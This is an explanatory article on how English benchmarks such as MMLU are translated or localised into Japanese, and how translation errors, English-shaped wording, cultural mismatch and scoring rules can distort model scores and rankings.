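# Why benchmarks translated from English can mislead about language models in Japanese and other distant languages

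## How English tests of language models are reused in Japanese

Researchers compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Each question, together with its answer options and correct answer, is called an item. Most of the well-known benchmarks were first written in English, and researchers often translate one to test how well a model works in Japanese. Translation usually costs less than writing a new test, and it gives a Japanese score to set beside the English one. The Japanese score is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on what the English items tested, how translation affected them, and how much the two languages and countries differ.

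### MMLU and its scoring

The English test behind many of these translations is Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional medicine and law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Many are practice questions for American exams, such as the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman drives past a "No salesmen" sign and is injured when an explosive charge buried in the driveway goes off. The test taker must decide whether he can recover damages from the owner. Each option combines a yes or no with a legal reason, and only one option is correct.

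Every item has four options, A to D, and an answer key lists the correct letter for each item. To run the test, a researcher gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and then a new question followed by "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each letter, and the most probable one counts as its answer. Accuracy is the share of items on which that answer matches the key.

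Random guessing among four options gives an average accuracy of 25%, the test's chance level. Low scores therefore overstate a model's knowledge. If it has learned a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to having learned one answer in five. Hendrycks and colleagues recorded 34.5% for crowd workers without special training and estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 90%. The largest version of GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020, reached 43.9%. The test is still in use. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) describes MMLU as a standard benchmark and analyses the answers of 4,272 models to it.

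### Translated, localised and native benchmarks

A Japanese test can be made in several ways, which an invented question about tenants' rights can illustrate. Suppose an English benchmark contains this question: "A tenant in Texas has a one-year lease at $1,200 a month. The lease is about to end, and the landlord would rather let the flat to someone else. May the landlord decline to renew?" Option A is "Yes, without giving a reason", and option C is "Only with just cause". The answer key marks A as correct.

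Translating a benchmark changes only the language of each question. The Japanese version of this one still concerns Texas and dollars, and the correct answer is still A. A model that answers correctly has read a question in Japanese and known, or guessed, something about Texas law.

In a localised benchmark, an adapter has also changed the content to suit the target country. The flat is now in Osaka and the rent is in yen. The law is different too: a landlord in Japan can refuse to renew an ordinary lease only with just cause, so the correct option is now C. An adapter who changed the city and the currency but not the answer key would mark correct answers wrong.

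A native benchmark is written in Japanese from the start. Its author may well ask about something else, such as the *kōshinryō*, a fee that many Japanese leases require the tenant to pay on renewal. Translating the Texas item, however carefully, would not have produced that question.

Japanese benchmarks include both translated tests and tests originally written in Japanese. Makaryan (2024) reports in *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages* that OpenAI had professional translators put MMLU's test questions into 14 languages. The translated version is called MMMLU, and EvalScope's *MMMLU*, a documentation page for benchmark-running software, lists Japanese among its languages. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024), a comparison of 35 models, uses two question sets built from Japanese Wikipedia, JEMHopQA and NIILC, which include questions on Japanese history, geography, society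 and notable people.

JMMLU, a Japanese version of MMLU, combines translated questions with new ones. Yin, Wang and colleagues took up to 150 questions from each MMLU subject (*Should We Respect LLMs?*, 2024). Ten translators at an English–Japanese translation firm machine-translated them, removed those that were hard to translate, irrelevant or at odds with Japanese culture, and revised the rest into fluent Japanese. Six subjects were dropped entirely, including US history, US foreign policy and professional law. Teachers from two Japanese cram schools then wrote new questions on school subjects. The test has 7,536 questions in 56 subjects.

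JMMLU therefore counts as localised, but its makers adapted it mostly by removing and adding items. They would probably have removed the question about the Texas lease, along with the rest of professional law, rather than rewritten it for a Japanese setting. The subjects on Japanese civics, history, geography and idioms contain 589 items, about one in thirteen, and most of the others come from the English test. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* simply calls JMMLU a translation of MMLU, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, still use JMMLU, alongside native tests, to evaluate a new family of models trained in Japan. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes a larger project of the same kind, in which the European Commission's translation department and a network of university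 translation programmes are localising MMLU into 11 languages.

### How Japanese differs from English

Typological distance is how much two languages differ in structure, such as word order and word formation, whatever their ancestry. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), for example, measures it as the share of grammatical features on which two languages differ.

Japanese is far from English by any of these measures. Comrie (2010), in *Japanese and the Other Languages of the World*, compared the two using the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of 142 structural features, and called them "typologically very different". He also found that neither is unusual. For each of the 127 features that the atlas covers for both languages, he calculated the percentage of the world's languages that share the Japanese value and the percentage that share the English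 one. The averages were 40.74% for Japanese and 40.84% for English. Japanese is distant from English in particular, and someone translating a test from Korean would meet many fewer of the differences described below.

| Feature | Japanese | Word for word | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb at the end | *John ga tegami o yon-da* | John (subject) letter (object) read-past | John read the letter |
| Particle after the noun | *Tookyoo kara* | Tokyo from | from Tokyo |
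| Describing clause before the noun | *gakusei ga katta hon* | student (subject) bought book | the book that the student bought |
| Omitted subject | *tegami o yon-da* | letter (object) read-past | I/we/he/she/they read the letter |
| Honorific verb | *o-ai-ni-natta* | met (respectful) | met, said of a person the speaker honours |
| Counter | *enpitsu san-bon* | pencil three-(long thing) | three pencils |
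| Mixed scripts, no spaces | アパートの家賃 (*apāto no yachin*) | flat (possessive) rent | the rent of the flat |

The Japanese sentence about the letter, from Dryer's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, puts the verb last and uses two short words called particles, *ga* and *o*, to mark who did the reading and what he read. Particles follow the noun, whereas English puts a preposition before it or relies on word order alone. Japanese also puts a clause that describes a noun before that noun, with no word corresponding to "that" or "which". Comrie finds this order in about 17% of the languages in the atlas's sample, against 72% for the English order. Both languages, however, put an adjective before its noun.

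One MMLU question is "In which of the following positions does a patient lie face down?" Yin and colleagues give the Japanese version as *kanja ga utsubuse ni naru taii wa dore ka*, which is word for word "patient (subject) face-down become position (topic) which (question)". The question phrase comes first in English but last in Japanese, so a translator has to restructure the sentence. Items whose options complete an unfinished sentence also have to be restructured, because the Japanese verb has to come after the part that the option supplies.

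Japanese sentences can be complete without a subject or object. Dryer, in *Expression of Pronominal Subjects*, translates *tegami o yon-da* as "I/we/he/she/they read the letter", and the reader must infer the subject from context. *Zero-pronoun Data Augmentation for Japanese-to-English Translation* (2021) treats these omissions as a difficulty for machine translation into English, which must supply the missing pronouns. Someone translating a benchmark from English into Japanese must instead decide which pronouns to drop.

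Japanese verbs also mark social relations. *J-UniMorph* (2024), a database of verb forms, divides the honorific system, *keigo*, into polite forms, respectful forms that raise the person spoken of, and humble forms that lower the speaker. The respectful form of "met" in the table comes from *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (2023), in an example where the speaker owes respect to Tanaka-san. Colleagues on casual terms could use the plain verb. English has no such verb forms, so a translator can learn little from an English original about which one to use.

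The politeness of a Japanese instruction can affect scores, though by how much depends on the model. Yin and colleagues phrased the instruction "answer the following question" at eight levels of politeness, from *o-kotae itadakemasen ka*, roughly "might I ask you to answer?", through the everyday *kotaete kudasai* to *kotaero kono yarō*, a command with an insult attached. On JMMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 44.8% with the insult and between 49.7% and 52.0% at the other seven levels. GPT-4 scored between 71.2% and 73.6% across all eight. Both models date from 2023, and GPT-3.5's large drop came from a wording that no benchmark would use. Among normal instructions, scores varied by about two percentage points for either model.

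Counting in Japanese also normally requires choosing a counter that fits the kind of thing counted, such as *-hon* (sometimes *-bon*) for long objects or *-hiki* for small animals, among many others. Linguists call these counters numeral classifiers. In English a number can stand directly before "pencils" or "dogs", and only substances such as water need a unit, as in "three glasses of water". In *Numeral Classifiers*, Gil surveyed 400 languages and found that 260, including English, have no numeral classifiers.

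Written Japanese mixes three scripts. Kanji, characters of Chinese origin, represent most content words. Hiragana, a syllabic script, is used for particles and endings, and katakana, also syllabic, is used mainly for loanwords. The phrase for "the rent of the flat" contains all three, with no spaces between words. A rule that counts words or compares answers word by word works directly on English text but needs an extra step in Japanese to find the words. When Yin and colleagues measured the length of summaries, they counted words in English and characters in Japanese and Chinese.

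### Structure, quantity of text and culture

People who call Japanese "distant" from English may be thinking of differences other than grammar, such as resource level, which is the amount of text in a language available for training models. This amount varies enormously between languages and is often estimated from a language's share of web pages.

Japanese is well supplied with text. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues gathered 216 billion tokens (the word fragments a model processes) of Japanese from FineWeb2, a multilingual web collection, compared with 567 billion of Chinese and 48 billion of Korean. Their other Japanese sources, such as patents, news and government documents, bring the Japanese total to about 645 billion. They had far more English than anything else. When the team gave every source the same weight, English made up 91.1% of the mixture and Japanese 3.5%. These counts are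 rough, because they depend on what the team chose to collect and how their software cuts each language into tokens, but they still show that languages with similar structures can have very different amounts of text. Korean grammar is much closer to Japanese than to English, with verbs at the end of the sentence and particles after nouns, yet FineWeb2 has less than a quarter as much Korean text as Japanese. Faroese, a Germanic language with fewer than 100,000 speakers, is close to English in structure but has very little text.

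Cultural distance covers differences in law, schooling, history, customs and everyday knowledge, and it can be large even where the language is almost the same. The lease question, for example, would mislead a tenant in Manchester even though it needs no translation. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) point out that a test written in the target language can be culturally shallow, for instance if it consists of simple factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, and that translators can adapt a translated test to local life.

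A low score in Japanese could reflect any of these distances, or none of them. Japanese is a useful case because a lack of text, the first explanation that comes to mind for many languages, is less plausible here.

### How common translated tests are

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of multilingual tests in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, and also compared scores with human judgments of the models. They started with about 370,000 papers posted between 2021 and 2024, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones based on their abstracts, and checked the rest by hand. That left 2,024 papers containing benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 61.4% were not translations, 13.2% were translated by humans, 8.8% by Google Translate, and 5.0% by OpenAI's GPT models. Other translation systems made up smaller shares.

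These figures suggest that translation is the exception. English was still the most frequent language in the collection, appearing close to 1,000 times, even though Wu and colleagues had excluded English-only benchmarks. Those appearances were in tests that also cover other languages.

In a more recent count, by contrast, Uppadhyay and colleagues classified every pairing of a dataset with a language in 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. They found that 56% of the pairs were translations from English, 36% native and 8% partly adapted. Datasets for Europe and East Asia relied on translation the most.

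The two results are compatible because the units differ. Wu and colleagues counted benchmarks, while Uppadhyay and colleagues counted pairs of a benchmark and a language. A test that its makers translate into 14 languages would add one to the first count and 14 to the second, while a native test in a single language would add one to each. Wu and colleagues also included every labelled dataset they could find, most commonly for text classification, such as sorting texts by topic or tone. Companies don't use many of those datasets when they announce new models. Uppadhyay and colleagues chose widely cited benchmarks and recent community efforts, and also examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Eight of the 23 (35%) reported no multilingual test. The others concentrated on a handful of benchmarks and made almost no use of the native ones in the audit. The later figures are therefore the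 better guide to where a published Japanese score is likely to have come from, although neither team gives a separate figure for Japanese.

### From a translated score to a claim about Japanese

Suppose a developer reports that a model scores 80% on a Japanese translation of MMLU and concludes that it is good at Japanese. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The translated item asks the same thing as the English item.
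2. Its wording is ordinary Japanese.
3. Its content is what users in Japan need.
4. The scoring works equally well in both languages.

Therefore the score shows the model's ability in Japanese.

Premise 1 requires the question and all four options to keep their meaning in translation, so that the option in the key is still the one correct answer. Premise 2 requires the translated item to read like something a Japanese exam writer might have written. An item can satisfy the first premise without satisfying the second. For example, a translation of the lease question might be accurate but keep every English pronoun and use an odd counter for the months.

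Premise 3 is about the choice of questions, so even a flawless translation of the Texas item into natural Japanese doesn't show whether the premise is true. How much this matters depends on what "ability in Japanese" means. Questions about Texas may serve as well as any others if the claim is only that the model can read Japanese and answer in it. But a claim that people in Osaka can rely on the model for advice about their leases needs Premise 3 to be true.

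Premise 4 concerns how the model's output is turned into a final percentage. Any scoring rule has to recognise right answers as reliably in Japanese as in English. Rules differ even for multiple-choice questions. Hendrycks and colleagues took the most probable of four letters as the model's answer, whereas Yin and colleagues accepted an answer if the correct option number appeared anywhere in the model's text. In tests with free answers, a correct answer can differ from the expected one in more ways in Japanese, because the language is written without spaces, uses three scripts and has different levels of politeness.

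Comparisons between languages depend on the same assumptions. If a model scores 88% in English and 80% in Japanese, the eight-point gap measures a weakness in Japanese only to the extent that the translated questions kept their meaning, their wording is as natural as the original, and the scoring is equally accurate in both languages.

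## Translation errors and what they do to scores

A translation error is a change in meaning or an omission made in translating an item. Some errors do little harm because a reader can work out the intended question. Others make the item impossible to answer correctly except by luck, and a few make it easier than the English original.

### How translation breaks an item

Mistranslation is the most familiar failure. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) cites an MMLU question about a species that bears one offspring at a time and has a "relatively long lifespan". An existing Ukrainian translation gives the species a long "life cycle" instead. A model can probably still answer, because the rest of the description points to the same option. The paper also reports that the option "Only I", where the I is a Roman numeral, was translated as "only me", which makes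 no sense as an answer about numbered statements.

Omitting a single word in translation can reverse a question's meaning. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat (2026) had leading language models translate science questions with a general-purpose instruction. The translations sometimes weakened or dropped the "except" in questions such as one that begins "Scientists consider all of the following except". Three of the four options then look correct, but the answer key still lists the fourth. A translation can also lose the entire question. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) found that one question in the Icelandic version of the same science test consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

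Inconsistently translated names cause problems in stories and conversations. Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues found many of them in English tests that they had machine-translated into Japanese for *Investigating the Effects of Translation Quality on LLM Performance*. If the software writes Kate as ケイト in one line and ケート in another, a reader may take these for two people, which matters if the question is about who knows a secret. Deliberately changing names can also introduce errors. In the Icelandic science test, one version of a question about the process that Louis Pasteur invented to reduce bacteria in milk attributes it to "Louis Guðmundsson".

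Translation can also make answer options identical or nearly identical. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat cite a genetics question with the options R, rr, Rr and RR, which differ only in number of letters and capitalisation. Many scripts, including those used for Japanese, have no capital letters, so converting the symbols makes some options the same. A Japanese version therefore has to keep the Latin letters.

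A translation error can make the answer key wrong. One item in the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test, offers a choice of countries and other territories, and the correct answer is Turkey. Ingimundarson and colleagues found that the translated option is *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for the bird, but the key still marks it as correct.

A translating model may also silently correct a mistake in the source. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat describe a programming exercise that asks for all divisors of a number, although the reference program leaves out the number itself. A capable model can detect the mismatch and rewrite the description to fit the program. The translated exercise is then better than the English one, so a higher score on it is not evidence of how well a model handles the language.

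Grammar in a translation can also reveal the answer. Winogrande, a test of common sense, asks which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence. In one item, people fear that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but one of them is not ruined. Yukhymenko and colleagues point out that the Ukrainian verb after the gap has a neuter ending. "Bed" is neuter and "blanket" is feminine, so the ending reveals the answer. Japanese verbs have no gender, but a counter word for long objects could reveal that the missing noun is "pencils" and not "books".

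### The arithmetic of broken items

Suppose a model answers 90% of sound items correctly. Translation has broken 8% of the items so badly that the model can only guess among four options, which gives it 25% on those. Its observed score is

0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.848, or 84.8%.

If all the English items are sound and the model scores 90% on them, the comparison shows a 5.2-point weakness in Japanese that the model does not have.

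More generally, let *b* be the share of broken items, *a* the accuracy on sound items and *c* the accuracy on broken ones. The observed score is (1 − *b*)*a* + *bc*, so the broken items lower the score from *a* by *b*(*a* − *c*). Strong models therefore lose more than weak ones. With the same broken items, a model that scores 50% on sound ones loses only two points.

Broken items also account for a growing share of mistakes as models improve. A model with 97% accuracy on sound items would score 91.2% overall, and six of the 8.8 percentage points it lost would come from broken items.

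Accuracy on broken items can differ from 25%. If every broken item had lost its "except", a model that read the Japanese carefully would be marked wrong every time, and the score in the first example would drop to 82.8%. When grammar reveals the answer, *c* can exceed *a*, in which case the translation raises the score.

### Two machine-translated tests in Japanese

Iseno and colleagues measured such losses in Japanese with two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or intend. ToMBench's questions are about characters in stories. FANToM's are about long conversations and include, for example, which of the characters know a certain fact. The team translated both tests with Llama 4 Scout, which had done better than the translation service DeepL on a sample. They asked five models 2,860 ToMBench questions and 3,280 FANToM questions in English and Japanese.

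The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ToMBench. The last two columns cover 60 of the Japanese questions, before and after people corrected the translation.

| Model | English | Japanese | Change | 60 questions, before | 60 questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 71.8 | −7.0 | 71.6 | 75.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.4 | 77.6 | −1.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7 | 73.3 | −6.4 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
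| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.5 | 70.5 | −6.0 | 61.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.2 | 62.0 | −11.2 | 65.0 | 71.6 |

Every model did worse on ToMBench in Japanese. On FANToM, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 fell by about five points, Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 rose by 1.7 and 3.1 points.

Correcting the translation helps separate the effect of its errors from the effect of a model's weaker Japanese, because the language stays the same. Workers went through the 60 ToMBench questions sentence by sentence and corrected 354 errors, about six per question. Four models then scored between 3.4 and 6.7 points higher, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored five points lower. The five models gained an average of 3.3 points, about half their average fall of 6.5 points in Japanese on the full test. If the 60 questions are typical, translation errors explain roughly half of the Japanese deficit on ToMBench.

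That estimate is uncertain. Each question is worth 1.7 points, so the largest gain amounts to four questions and Claude's loss to three. A fair coin lands the same way four times in a row about one time in eight, so chance could explain any single model's change. The improvement in four of the five models is stronger evidence, but their results are not independent because all five answered the same questions. The small changes also suggest that most of the 354 errors did not affect scores.

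Correction made even less difference on FANToM. Workers fixed 768 errors in 20 conversations, yet no model's score on the 72 main questions moved by more than 1.4 points, or about one question. The two tests had similar error rates, 3.1 per 100 characters in ToMBench and 3.4 in FANToM, but more of FANToM's errors were minor. In a long conversation, an error may also fall in a passage the question isn't about.

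For each of five models, Iseno and colleagues then correlated the number of translation errors in a question with whether the model got it wrong. They separated accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, from fluency errors, which concern the Japanese text itself. Inconsistent names counted as fluency errors, although they can change who did what. The correlation was higher for accuracy errors than for fluency errors in all five models. The correlation for accuracy errors was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, at between 0.18 and 0.24. For fluency errors, it was significant only for Llama 3.3, at 0.19.

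These relationships are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers. Qwen3's results had almost no correlation with accuracy errors (0.045), yet its score rose 6.6 points after correction, which is hard to explain except by the small sample. Harder questions may also have longer texts and therefore more translation errors, so the errors could occur alongside wrong answers without causing them.

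Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied machine-translated benchmarks in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. They accounted for whether a model had answered the English version correctly and whether the English item was itself faulty. Translation errors were still associated with measurable drops in accuracy, so an item's difficulty in English cannot fully explain those drops.

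### How errors change the order of models

Developers often use benchmarks to choose between models, and a drop in scores that affected every model alike would not change that choice. If two models both guess on broken items, the one that is more accurate on sound items still ranks higher.

Translation errors can change the ranking of two models if one gets more of the broken items right. Suppose model A gets 90% of sound items right and model B 88%, and 8% of the items are broken, as before. A guesses on the broken items, gets 25% of them right, and scores 84.8% overall. B recognises the English question behind the garbled Japanese, perhaps because the original was in its training data, and gets 75% of them right. Its score is 0.92 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.75, or 87.0%. B now leads by 2.2 points, although A is more accurate on the items that make sense in Japanese.

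Translation errors may also have produced much of Claude 4 Sonnet's advantage in Japanese on ToMBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash was narrowly ahead of Claude in English, but Claude led by 4.3 points in Japanese. On the 60 questions, Claude led Gemini by 11.7 points before correction, and afterwards both scored 75.0%, as did GPT-4o. The sample is too small to settle how much of the advantage came from translation errors.

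Yukhymenko and colleagues found a larger reversal in Turkish when they tested four models on an existing translation of Winogrande and on their own new one. On the older version, Qwen3 8B tied for first place with Gemma 3 12B at 57.1%. On the new version, Gemma rose to 63.5%, while Qwen3 fell to 54.5% and came last. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so the kind of leak found in Ukrainian cannot be the cause. Two of the models scored below 52% on the older translation, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

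### A case where machine translation did little harm

Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion from a much wider range of languages in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*. They used NLLB, a translation model, to put four tests into 198 languages. In the tests, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, which of two statements is the more plausible cause or effect, or which of two endings suits a story. Each test already had human translations in 7 to 15 languages. The team found negligible differences between scores on the human and machine translations, and called machine translation a reliable alternative. In the 2025 version of the study, however, Rajaee and colleagues judged it not yet fully reliable.

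The differences were probably so small because these tests have only two or three possible answers, so guessing gets a half or a third of the items right, and because the models were much weaker than current ones. If a model scores 65% on sound items and 50% on broken ones, the formula for the loss gives a drop of 1.2 points when 8% of the items are broken. With the same translation quality, a strong model would lose several times as many points on a four-option test.

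The form of the tests probably helped too. Two sentences that mean the same thing usually still do after a clumsy translation, but an MMLU item depends on exact terms and four options that have to stay distinct. So the result is good evidence about short texts with simple labels, but much weaker evidence about a translated professional exam.

### How many items are faulty

In a study by Ingimundarson and colleagues, three Icelandic linguists rated samples of items from 12 benchmarks as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They judged fewer than 10% of the sampled items from a machine-translated MMLU valid, although the sample had only 28 items and the raters often disagreed. None of the raters found a valid item in a sample of 250 from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best continuation of a text. The Icelandic Winogrande, which people had translated and localised, had no severely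 flawed items in a sample of 109.

How people use a model to translate seems to matter as much as which model they choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both Icelandic versions of ARC-Challenge, the science test with the "Pasteur" question. The raters found 20% of the items valid and 37% severely flawed in one version, compared with 55% valid and 7% severely flawed in the other.

Even a benchmark described as human-translated may contain machine translation errors. The Belebele paper reports that experts translated the benchmark without software. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that some of the Icelandic translators used it anyway, because the translation confuses Turkey the country with turkey the bird, a mistake no fluent speaker would make.

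These percentages cannot be used directly in the formula as the share of broken items. "Severely flawed" includes clumsy translations that a model might still understand, and the team did not measure the effect on scores. In at least some cases, the raters also knew which benchmarks were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. Japanese has far more text for training translation systems than Icelandic, so benchmarks translated into Japanese probably have lower error rates, but none of the studies discussed here includes a comparable audit of the main Japanese tests.

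### What better translation and native review can fix

Many older benchmarks have errors because software translated the question and each option separately. It translated an option such as "increase" without the sentence it completes. Newer methods translate the whole item at once and use more computing time to check the translation.

In one method from Yukhymenko and colleagues, a language model writes several translations of an item, ranks them repeatedly, changing their order each time to avoid favoring any position, and then corrects the top-ranked one. A second model compared the resulting Ukrainian MMLU with Global-MMLU, a widely used earlier translation. It preferred the new version for 8,750 items and the old one for 2,016, and the rest were ties. Across the languages tested, the new translations raised average scores by 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.4 on Winogrande.

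Higher scores are only indirect evidence of better translation, since a translation that gives away the answer also raises them. The automatic method had mixed results compared with an earlier Bulgarian version made with the help of professional translators. All four models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on the earlier version of Winogrande, but they scored higher on the automatic versions of HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge.

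NVIDIA and AI4Bharat added human review to a similar process for Indian languages. They wrote separate instructions for each benchmark, for example to keep formulas and code unchanged. A language model scored every translation out of 100 and sent anything below 98 for correction. This reduced items with major or critical errors from 1,721 to 170. Native speakers then read all the items that still failed and a random fifth of those that had passed. They rejected 26.9% of the passing items they read. The share of reviewed items they judged valid ranged from 46.6% in Tamil to 95.9% in Nepali.

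The team corrected the errors the reviewers found, but no one had read the other four fifths of the items that passed the automatic check. If those resemble the sample, about a fifth of all the items that passed are still faulty in the finished tests.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people read nearly all the translations in *BenchMAX*. They machine-translated tests of reasoning, programming and other skills into 16 languages, including Japanese, and had three native speakers who also knew English edit each item. Editors of the science questions needed at least a bachelor's degree. A program checked formal requirements, and a language model scored the edited translations and explained any errors. Items that failed went back to the editors, and each dataset went through at least three rounds. A fourth person was supposed to choose among the three versions but tended to pick whichever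 came first, so the team had GPT-4o-mini compare them in pairs, in both orders.

Some items needed preparation before they were translated and edited. One asks for an advertisement without the words "mileage" and "fuel", and a program checks the answer for them. In a translated test, the program has to look for the same words that the translated instruction forbids. Huang and colleagues marked such words with symbols before translation so that software could find them afterwards. This raised the share of words recovered from 68% to about 90% in the four languages they tried.

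The whole procedure changed scores more on some tasks than on others. On science questions, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B scored 2.1 and 2.5 points higher on the reviewed items than on raw output from Google Translate, averaged across languages. On a test of tool use, in which a model has to call the right software function, the differences were 21.3 and 35.1 points. The gap between the two models on that test was 3.7 points with the raw translation and 17.5 with the reviewed one. When GPT-4o-mini did the translating, both models scored almost as high on tool use as they did with the reviewed version, but more than 20 points lower on the instruction-following test. GPT-4o-mini sometimes carried out instructions instead of translating them.

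Checking a translation against its English source cannot correct errors in the source. Huang and colleagues chose a different science test over MMLU partly because MMLU's answer key contains many errors, which a faithful translation carries into every language. Reviewers who compare a translation with its source may also accept a sentence that has the right meaning but is written in translationese, wording shaped by English that native writers would seldom produce.

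## Traces of English in translated questions

The second assumption behind a translated score is that the questions are worded in ordinary Japanese. A translated question can be free of mistakes and still not read like ordinary Japanese. Here are two translations of an invented question, "If a tenant wants to renew his lease, what should he do?"

| | Japanese | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| English-shaped | もし借主が彼の契約を更新したいならば、彼は何をするべきか。(*Moshi karinushi ga kare no keiyaku o kōshin shitai naraba, kare wa nani o suru beki ka*) | if tenant (subject) he-of contract (object) renew-want if, he (topic) what (object) do should (question) |
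| Natural | 契約を更新したい借主は、どうすればよいか。(*Keiyaku o kōshin shitai karinushi wa, dō sureba yoi ka*) | contract (object) renew-want tenant (topic), how do-if good (question) |

Both sentences are grammatical and ask the same thing. The English-shaped one follows the English clause by clause and keeps "his" and "he", which a Japanese writer would leave out. The natural one turns the condition into a description of the tenant. The English-shaped version is translationese, which is unidiomatic but not wrong. A translation error can read smoothly and still change the question, as it would if the translator of the natural version had written *kaiyaku* ("cancel") for *kōshin* ("renew").

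Professional translators produce translationese too. Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) note in *TyDi QA* that human translations tend to keep the word order of the source, even in languages such as Czech that allow many orders, and to use more formal language. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) list four known features of translated text: it is simpler, more explicit and closer to standard usage, and it carries over patterns from the source.

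### Why English traces could raise or lower a score

Most language models are trained on far more English than Japanese. A translated question that keeps English word order and idiom may therefore resemble the patterns most common in a model's training data, or even the original English item if that was in the data. Either resemblance makes the question easier for the model than one originally written in Japanese. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites Park and colleagues, who found that models trained on translated data adapt to the traces of translation and then score higher on benchmarks with the same traces.

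Unnatural wording can also lower a model's score. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) studied a test of factual knowledge built by translating sentence templates and then inserting names. The resulting sentences were often ungrammatical in languages where nouns change their endings. When Semenov and Sennrich instead used whole-sentence translations from Google Translate and ChatGPT, scores rose significantly in four Slavic languages, and five languages from other families showed a similar pattern. Because many of the original sentences were ungrammatical, the study gives weaker support for expecting lower scores when the wording is grammatical but odd.

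### Sentence pairs translated separately

The best-known early finding about traces of translation concerns how many words two sentences share. Artetxe and colleagues studied natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Models of the time tended to answer "implies" when the sentences shared many words. For XNLI, a test of this skill in 15 languages, professional translators translated the two sentences of each English pair independently. In Japanese, which XNLI does not cover, "doctor" might become *isha* in one sentence and *ishi* in the other. Both words are correct, but the two sentences now share fewer words than the English pair did.

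Artetxe and colleagues trained a multilingual model on English pairs. "Implies" was the right answer for a third of the items, but the model gave it for 32.4% of the English items and only 27.0% of the translated ones. They then trained the same model on pairs they had machine-translated into Finnish, again one sentence at a time. The average gap between English and the other 14 languages shrank from 10.0 points to 7.3, even though XNLI has no Finnish items. Training on translated text thus removed about a quarter of the apparent weakness in other languages.

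To check this, the team had Spanish speakers write 2,490 new pairs. The models trained in Finnish and English scored about the same on these (81.1% and 81.0%). On a professional English translation of the same pairs, the Finnish-trained model scored slightly higher (78.3% against 77.5%). Its advantage therefore depended on the pairs being translated, not on any particular language.

Artetxe and colleagues distinguish this problem from translationese because each sentence may be natural on its own, even though the two sentences match less well. Multiple-choice items can have the same problem if software translates the question and options separately. The effect is probably not the same size in current models, because researchers usually test them without first training them on thousands of English examples of the same task.

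### Questions collected without translation

Clark and colleagues avoided translation in TyDi QA by collecting questions directly in 11 languages, including Japanese. Annotators read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article in their own language and wrote a question that they wanted answered and that the opening did not answer. The question did not have to be about the article's topic, so an opening about apples might lead someone to ask which disease Steve Jobs died of. The team then searched Wikipedia in that language for an article that might answer the question, and annotators marked the answer if the article contained one.

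The resulting questions share few words with the text around their answers. The average overlap in Arabic is 0.26 words, compared with 1.29 in XQuAD, a set of English questions and passages that professionals translated into ten languages. The English parts of the two tests, which nobody translated, differ about as much (0.38 and 1.52), so translation cannot be the main reason for the gap. The people who wrote XQuAD's questions could see the answers and reused their words. Clark and colleagues give no overlap figure for Japanese, whose lack of spaces broke some of the software.

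When questions are collected this way, each language has its own questions and its own Wikipedia, so scores in different languages are not comparable. One model from 2019 scored 40.6 in Japanese and 81.7 in Arabic at finding the passage with the answer. Human annotators also scored lower in Japanese, 65.1 against 85.4. Nobody can tell how much of the model's gap comes from harder questions, from the articles or from the model's ability in Japanese.

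### Models trained on translated instructions

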